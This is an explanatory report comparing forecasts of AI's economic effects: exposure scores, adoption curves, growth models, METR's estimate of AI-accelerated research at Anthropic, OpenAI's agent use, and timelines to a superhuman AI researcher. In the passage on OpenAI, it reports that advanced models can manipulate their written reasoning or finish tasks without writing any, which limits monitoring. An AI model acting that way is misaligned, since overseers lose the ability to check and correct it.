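Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, apply a minimum rule to individual pieces of work, keeping the more conservative of two estimates of what AI could do. The 2026 revision of their study has four stages of capability: machine learning before ChatGPT, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. Three language models break each task in the O*NET database into smaller parts and estimate, for every stage, how much time AI would save and how much of the work it could complete. The models make the first estimate from the technology alone and the second with economic, regulatory and organisational constraints.

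The exposure score of a task is:

E = ⅓·[A + B + (100 − C)]

A is the time saved, B is the part AI can complete, and C is the advantage that people still have, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Average exposure across occupations rises from 12 for early machine learning to 27 for chatbots, 36 for reasoning models and 45 for agents. From early machine learning to agents, exposure rises by 65 points for computer programmers and 9 points for dishwashers.

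The minimum rule applies only to A and B, which weakens it. If the law completely forbids AI from doing a task, A and B should both be zero. But the task still scores 27 if people have little advantage at it (C = 20). The score is too high to count as the share of work that a typical employer could automate. The score also includes no diffusion curve, so a score of 45 doesn't imply that employers will reach 45% by any particular date.

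The constraints do not appear to make the scores match actual use more closely. Across 141 occupations, the rise in exposure from the first stage to the last correlates at 0.71 with the share of workers who use generative AI. An older measure by Eloundou and colleagues, based on how much time a language model could save, correlates at 0.73. Constraints may matter more for automation than for workers' use of generative AI, much of which is informal.

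The link between exposure and jobs is also uncertain. The 2025 version associated higher exposure with lower employment. The revision compares early 2023 with early 2026 and finds that employment fell about 1.9% more for each extra 12 points of exposure. The standard error is 1.45 percentage points, so the true difference could be zero.

### Economic forecasts with an adoption curve

Economists who forecast the effect of AI on growth usually multiply shares and add an explicit adoption curve. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) does this for the OECD, and *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) does it for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The investment bank Goldman Sachs has published a series of forecasts since 2023. Fortune has reported the bank's estimate of how much work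 AI could automate (2026) and the bank's timetable (2025).

| Forecast | Work affected | Saving on that work | Adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filippucci and colleagues | 20% to 60% of tasks, depending on country and scenario | 30% | About 30% to 60% of firms in leading countries by 2034 | 0.03 to 1.2 points a year on income growth |
| Arnon | 40% of GDP, of which 23% is worth automating | 25% of labour costs, rising to 40% | Based on earlier digital technologies | Productivity 1.5% higher by 2035 |
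| Goldman Sachs | 25% of work hours | – | Gains from 2027 to the late 2030s | Labour productivity 15% higher at full adoption |

#### The OECD's three speeds

Filippucci and colleagues calculate the gain in each industry over ten years as:

Gain = saving on a task × share of tasks exposed × increase in adoption

In finance, about 48% of tasks are exposed to AI. If adoption rose by 35 percentage points, productivity there would rise by 0.30 × 0.48 × 0.35, or about 5%. A model of world trade then calculates how such gains change prices and incomes in each country. In some Latin American and Central and Eastern European countries, cheaper imports from countries that use more AI account for up to half of the benefit.

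The adoption curves are based on those of earlier technologies. Ten years after becoming easy to use, electricity had reached 23% of its potential users, computers and the internet 40%, and mobile phones 60%. In the central scenario, which follows computers and the internet, AI adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person, with the United States near the top of that range. The gains are about 50% larger on average if adoption follows the path of mobile phones, and about 40% smaller if it follows that of electricity.

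These paths are slower than most adoption surveys suggest. Ireland starts at about 7% and reaches roughly 30% to 60% by 2034. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that is a growth rate (r) of 0.17 to 0.30, compared with about 0.46 in the ONS's figures for Britain. But the OECD researchers count only intensive use in a firm's core work, which spreads more slowly than occasional chatbot use. They note that recent growth in business adoption fits the mobile-phone path. They still prefer the slower path because firms need to invest in data, skills and reorganisation, but these limits affect the forecast only through that choice of path.

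The choice also explains much of the difference between countries. Mexico starts at 0.2%, and because every country follows the same curve, it is still on the flat early part in 2034. If Mexican firms learned from American ones and caught up faster, the forecast would be too low.

An earlier OECD paper, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in highly exposed countries. The newer figures are lower partly because they count only gains from further adoption, not those that firms have already made.

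#### Penn Wharton's 23%

Arnon multiplies more shares:

Productivity gain = exposed share × share worth automating × labour cost saving × labour's share of income × adoption rate

Full adoption would raise productivity by only 1.4%, given an exposed share of 40%, of which 23% is worth automating, a saving of 25% and an assumed labour share of 60%. The forecast rises to 3.7% by 2075 because AI improves, more tasks become worth automating and exposed industries expand. The boost to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and fades as adoption saturates.

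The 23% factor matters most. It is Svanberg and colleagues' estimate for computer vision, which predates the fall in costs that general models brought. Without this factor, the gain by 2035 would be around 6% instead of 1.5%, much closer to the OECD's central estimate for the United States, a total of almost 10% over ten years.

Even the exposed share depends on how exposure is defined. Arnon and the economist Daron Acemoglu used the same task ratings, but Acemoglu found that 20% of GDP was exposed, half of Arnon's figure. Arnon included tasks for which AI could do 50% to 90% of the work, which Acemoglu left out.

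#### Goldman Sachs's long wait

Goldman's forecasts depend on when firms adopt AI. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the bank's March 2023 forecast as an extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. *Goldman Lifts US Global Long Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (Advisor Perspectives, 2023) reports that in October 2023 the bank expected AI to add only 0.1 points to US growth in 2027 and 0.4 in 2034. If the boost rose steadily between those years, GDP would be about 2% higher by the end of 2034, far below the 15% gain in labour productivity expected at full adoption.

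Slow adoption can explain part of that gap. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* also names regulatory barriers, how capable AI becomes, and how much other technology investment AI spending displaces. If firms buy AI instead of other software, some of the benefit replaces growth that forecasters already expected. A July article in Fortune (2026) gives Goldman's timeline as 8 to 12 years, which the bank based on the spread of information technology.

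Goldman's jobs forecast follows from the same productivity figure. It relies on a pattern reported by the Miami Herald, in which each 1% gain in productivity from technology has tended to raise job destruction by about half a percentage point over the next two years. A 15% gain would imply a rise of about 7.5 percentage points, close to the 6% to 7% of jobs that the bank expects AI to displace. If the productivity gain is smaller or takes longer to arrive, the estimate of displaced jobs would change too.

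### When capability and adoption both change

GATE models rapid growth in capability and assumes that adoption follows immediately. The OECD and Penn Wharton forecasts let adoption grow over time, but they start from ratings of what language models could do in 2023 and make limited allowance for improvement. This difference largely explains why GATE produces growth of 20% a year while the other forecasts add a percentage point or less to annual growth.

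A simple way to join the two is to track tasks by the date when AI becomes able to do them:

A(t) = ∫₀ᵗ f′(s)·P(t − s) ds

A is the share of tasks automated, f′(s) is the rate at which tasks become feasible at time s, and P is the share of those tasks that firms have automated t − s years later. P accounts for both approval delays and diffusion.

Suppose the feasible share rises steadily from zero to 100% over eight years. Adoption then spreads across half of the tasks as it did for the office work in the earlier example, and across the other half as it did for the clinical work. Adoption now means that the firm actually automates the task.

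| Year | Feasible | Automated | Automated if everything is feasible after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 11% | 21% |
| 8 | 100% | 40% | 58% |
| 12 | 100% | 69% | 80% |
| 16 | 100% | 87% | 95% |

In the model, people still do 60% of the work when AI first becomes able to do every task. Automation reaches 50% after 9.3 years. Halving the time AI needs to master all tasks, from eight years to four, brings the 50% point forward by only 2.4 years, to 6.9 years. Doubling both diffusion speeds brings it forward to 7.8 years, and halving the approval delay brings it forward to 8.4 years.

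The result depends on P staying the same as AI becomes more capable. Regulators might approve more capable systems sooner, or using those systems might require less reorganisation. Capability would then speed up automation both by making tasks feasible earlier and by shortening the wait afterwards.

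## Whether more capable AI removes the limits on automation

Forecasters disagree about whether approval and adoption will speed up as AI becomes more capable. Some expect people and institutions to determine the speed however capable AI becomes. Others point out that many delays consist of work, such as cleaning up records or connecting software, and expect capable AI to do that work too.

### AI as a normal technology

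The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

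"AI as Normal Technology" separates progress in AI methods from the products built on them and from people's use of those products. A developer can release a better model to everyone in a day. Making a dependable product takes longer, because a system that passes its tests may still fail in conditions that nobody tested. One tool for predicting sepsis, for example, looked accurate when its maker validated it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The paper argues that use therefore lags decades behind invention where mistakes are dangerous. Even a reliable product changes little until people learn to use it and organisations rearrange their work, as factories had to do for electric motors. Faster progress in methods shortens only the first stage.

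Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the view in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their position does not depend on a plateau. They disagree both with people who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and with people who treat today's institutions as fixed. They think the limits can change, but only if people act to change them. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They ask whether trials could become faster too, perhaps through more testing in simulations.

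They also doubt that AI will soon automate its own development. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their CRUX project, frontier agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, but expert reviewers clearly rejected them. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, because one round of rejections can't show how quickly the agents are improving.

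One objection to the original essay is that AI could shorten the later stages as well, by speeding up AI research, generating missing data and doing the integration work that firms find hard. Where established firms remain slow, new ones built around AI could take their customers. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which has no bearing on whether it is right.

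### How fast Anthropic's research is moving

The best evidence for the first of these effects comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For 11 weeks, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training records and staffing data and interviewed about 15 of its employees, but they did not test the unreleased models. Most of the METR staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

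Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, report how much the estimate depends on the analysis:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's capabilities index | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
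| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |

Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone can't rule out a very small acceleration. Anthropic had also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which may make the later rise look larger. METR based its judgement on other evidence too, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

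METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That finding matters most to this dispute, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

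A factor of two matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by that much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

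### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more. Effective compute is the product of training compute and software efficiency, so their growth rates add. Call these rates g_T and g_S. If total growth doubles while g_T stays the same, software must improve faster by a factor of:

2 + g_T/g_S

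The factor is 3 if software and computing power contribute equally and 2.5 if software contributes twice as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties.

Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With the same computing power, two to three times as much progress then requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times as much labour. This is equivalent to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside the company.

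In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. They voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, METR (2026) had already criticised the small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated.

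Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the speed-up is due to AI. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a company has good reason to buy more computing power to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Suppose labour and experiment compute both double, so that progress doubles. Doubling labour alone would have multiplied progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, giving less than half of the extra speed. Tadepalli concludes that, on such assumptions, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because Tadepalli's argument concerns the chips that run experiments. If Tadepalli is right, further acceleration will need many more chips, and factories will still have to make them even if AI helps with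 the design.

### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI published figures on its own research in September 2026. Its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn describes this as more than three days of research output, but eWeek explains that the figure counts running time. It equals 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human workday, including the hours of agents launched by other agents. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday, so the figure measures how heavily agents are used rather than what they produce.

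According to the same release, experiments per researcher were at their highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents now solved most of those problems. However, high-level planning was a minimal share of what researchers delegated, and people still chose which ideas to pursue. OpenAI's stated goal is to have an AI system that sets its own research questions by March 2028.

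Even at OpenAI, which builds the agents, people use them very unevenly. Computing for the median researcher's agents cost more than $600 a day, compared with more than $7,000 at the 90th percentile. Some of this difference probably reflects different jobs, but Kahn reports that most people there use agents sparingly and hesitantly. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, because people need time to learn to work with a new tool.

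OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI progress "to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". Researchers check agents partly by reading their written reasoning, but advanced models can manipulate that reasoning or complete some complex tasks without writing any. More capable AI could therefore make this limit more restrictive. Pachocki also expects, and hopes, that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

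### Why AI research can run ahead of the economy

An AI company that automates its own research avoids most of the obstacles that delay automation elsewhere. It owns the code and the records of past experiments. No law requires a licensed person to sign off on a training run. The company is also the customer, so it doesn't have to persuade a cautious buyer, such as a hospital, to adopt the system. A failed experiment usually wastes only time and computing power, and a program can score many of the results.

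OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, or roughly $12,600 in a month of 21 working days. The median AI adopter among Ramp's customers spent $12 per employee a month, about a thousandth as much. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since OpenAI runs its own models, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

AI research could therefore become almost fully automated while most offices still used AI for emails. Better models would reach those offices quickly through software they already had, but they would still have to change how they work. The rest of the economy would still face limits from its own data, rules and machinery.

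### Which delays AI can shorten

A delay usually combines work that AI can do with waiting that it can't avoid. Let a be the share of the delay that AI can work on and k the factor by which it speeds up that share. The fraction of the original delay that remains is:

1 − a + a/k

The parts of a project that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster the whole project can go. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a firm's five-year reorganisation is 80% technical work and AI does that part ten times faster, the project takes 1.4 years. With infinitely fast AI, it would still take one year, because the other 20% is work like negotiations and decisions, which AI doesn't speed up.

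The Swedish mammography trial would have gained much less. Enrolment took about 20 of its 57 months, and waiting for cancers to appear took up to 24 more. If AI had sped up everything else tenfold, the trial would still have taken about 45 months. Using more clinics could have shortened enrolment, and regulators could have accepted an earlier measure of success, but people would have had to make those decisions.

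| Limit | What AI could supply | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Checked practice problems, simulations, methods that need fewer examples | Access to private records, rare events, physical measurements |
| Regulation | Applications, analysis of evidence, drafts of technical standards | Following patients, deciding what the law should permit |
| Adoption | Integration, staff training, redesigned procedures | Managers' decisions, trust, agreement on who is liable |
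| Physical capacity | Better designs and schedules | Building robots, power plants and chip factories |

#### Data

AI already produces its own training data for tasks whose results can be checked. Faster AI research could also make models learn more from each example, which would help with jobs that leave few records. But AI can't find out how an insurer settled its disputes if the insurer won't share its records, or make rare road hazards occur more often.

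AI agents working inside a firm would record much of what they do. These records could considerably ease the shortage of task-specific data, but the firm has to adopt the agents first.

#### Approval and trust

AI can write a regulatory application in a day and help an overloaded regulator read it. The European Union postponed its high-risk rules partly because technical standards were late, and AI could speed up drafting them. But a more capable system is still barred from work that the law reserves for people, such as therapy in Illinois. Legislators can change such laws quickly when they want to, as Texas did when it legalised software for legal documents within months of a court's ban in 1999.

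Trust is harder to speed up when it depends on evidence that errors are rare. To be 95% confident that a system fails less often than a rate p, you need about 3/p cases in a row without a failure. For a rate of one in 10,000, that is 30,000 cases. One hospital with ten suitable cases a day would need more than eight years, while 100 such hospitals pooling their results would need a month. Better AI doesn't reduce the number of cases needed, but more hospitals may be willing to take part if the AI is better. Old cases with known outcomes can replace some of the new ones if they resemble future cases closely enough.

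#### Integration and new firms

More capable AI looks most likely to help with the barrier that ranked highest in the 2026 UK government survey, a lack of skills. An agent can do skilled work itself, such as connecting an accounts system to a firm's old database. OpenAI says capable models let businesses fix processes that once took too much specialist time, and that its own teams use agents to solve infrastructure problems. OpenAI sells such models, and its teams are not typical customers, but agents have been improving quickly at this kind of ordinary technical work. Firms still have to give the agent access to their systems and decide what their employees will do afterwards.

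A new firm has no old procedures to change, but it may have trouble getting a licence, and it lacks the records that an established competitor has collected for decades. It also needs time to grow. If the ratio of new firms' output to old firms' output rises by half every year, the new firms take about six years to go from 1% to 10% of the market and another 11 to reach 90%. Entry could be much faster in software, where a firm can serve a million new customers without building anything. Established firms might also copy the newcomers sooner than they would have changed on their own.

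### Why the AI Futures Project now says 2027

METR's assessment changed some forecasts within days. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published new dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. In August, the group's most bullish member had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

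Lifland and colleagues take METR's estimates to mean that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7-fold. (If progress doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, the factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) They then estimate the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
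| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in research speed-up per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than agreement between five independent forecasts, because the methods rely heavily on data about one company. Some also use the staff's own reports.

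Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Either the model's probability was too low or METR's estimate is too high. Suppose the 4% was reasonable, and METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it was real and 20% of the time if it wasn't. The chance that it is real would then be only about 14%. The model may not deserve that much trust, and Lifland and colleagues are looking for its errors. But keeping only the runs that match METR's figure means assuming the figure is right, when it is an uncertain estimate.

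### Forecasts of different milestones

Other published forecasts are up to two decades later. Several of them predict something else.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces all of a company's AI researchers | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
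| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% chance before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median) |
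| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 (median) |

Patel, a podcaster, said he had changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November. Erdil, lead author of the GATE model, gave his figures in a debate that Patel published two weeks later as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The institute's medians, from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), assume that the milestone arrives this century and would be later without that assumption.

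The ten years between Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 may mostly reflect different milestones. Patel's date is for AI that matches every expert, while Erdil's is for full automation, which also requires firms to use that AI. In the earlier worked example, which used invented delays, machines were doing 87% of the work eight years after AI could do all of it. Someone who accepted Patel's date could therefore also expect nearly full automation around 2040.

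The difference in milestones can't explain the gap between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the institute's panel. The panel was asked about beating 90th-percentile professionals, which is easier than beating top experts, yet its medians are about 20 years later. The panel's milestone does require success in every occupation, while Lifland and colleagues require it on virtually all tasks, so one profession that is hard to automate could delay the panel's date. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's assessment and the mathematical results that helped change Patel's mind. A new survey might give earlier dates, but only a very large revision would close the gap.

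Erdil and the AI Futures Project also disagree about capability itself. Erdil gives a probability of 20%, compared with the group's 35% to 65%, even though Erdil's deadline is a year later. However, Erdil's estimate covers only AI that arrives through an intelligence explosion. Some of the remaining difference may come from the group's assumption that nobody deliberately slows down. If Pachocki is right that slowdowns will become common, a forecaster could accept the group's reasoning and still give a later date.

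*Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), a joint statement by the two camps, describes a future in which AI has an economic impact comparable to the internet's but still fails at some routine tasks in 2029. A year later, the camps published conflicting views on the same day. Kapoor and colleagues expressed doubts about AI's ability to do open-ended research, while Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for AI that can replace a company's best researchers to 2027. If that forecast is right, frontier agents should soon be writing papers that CRUX's reviewers accept.
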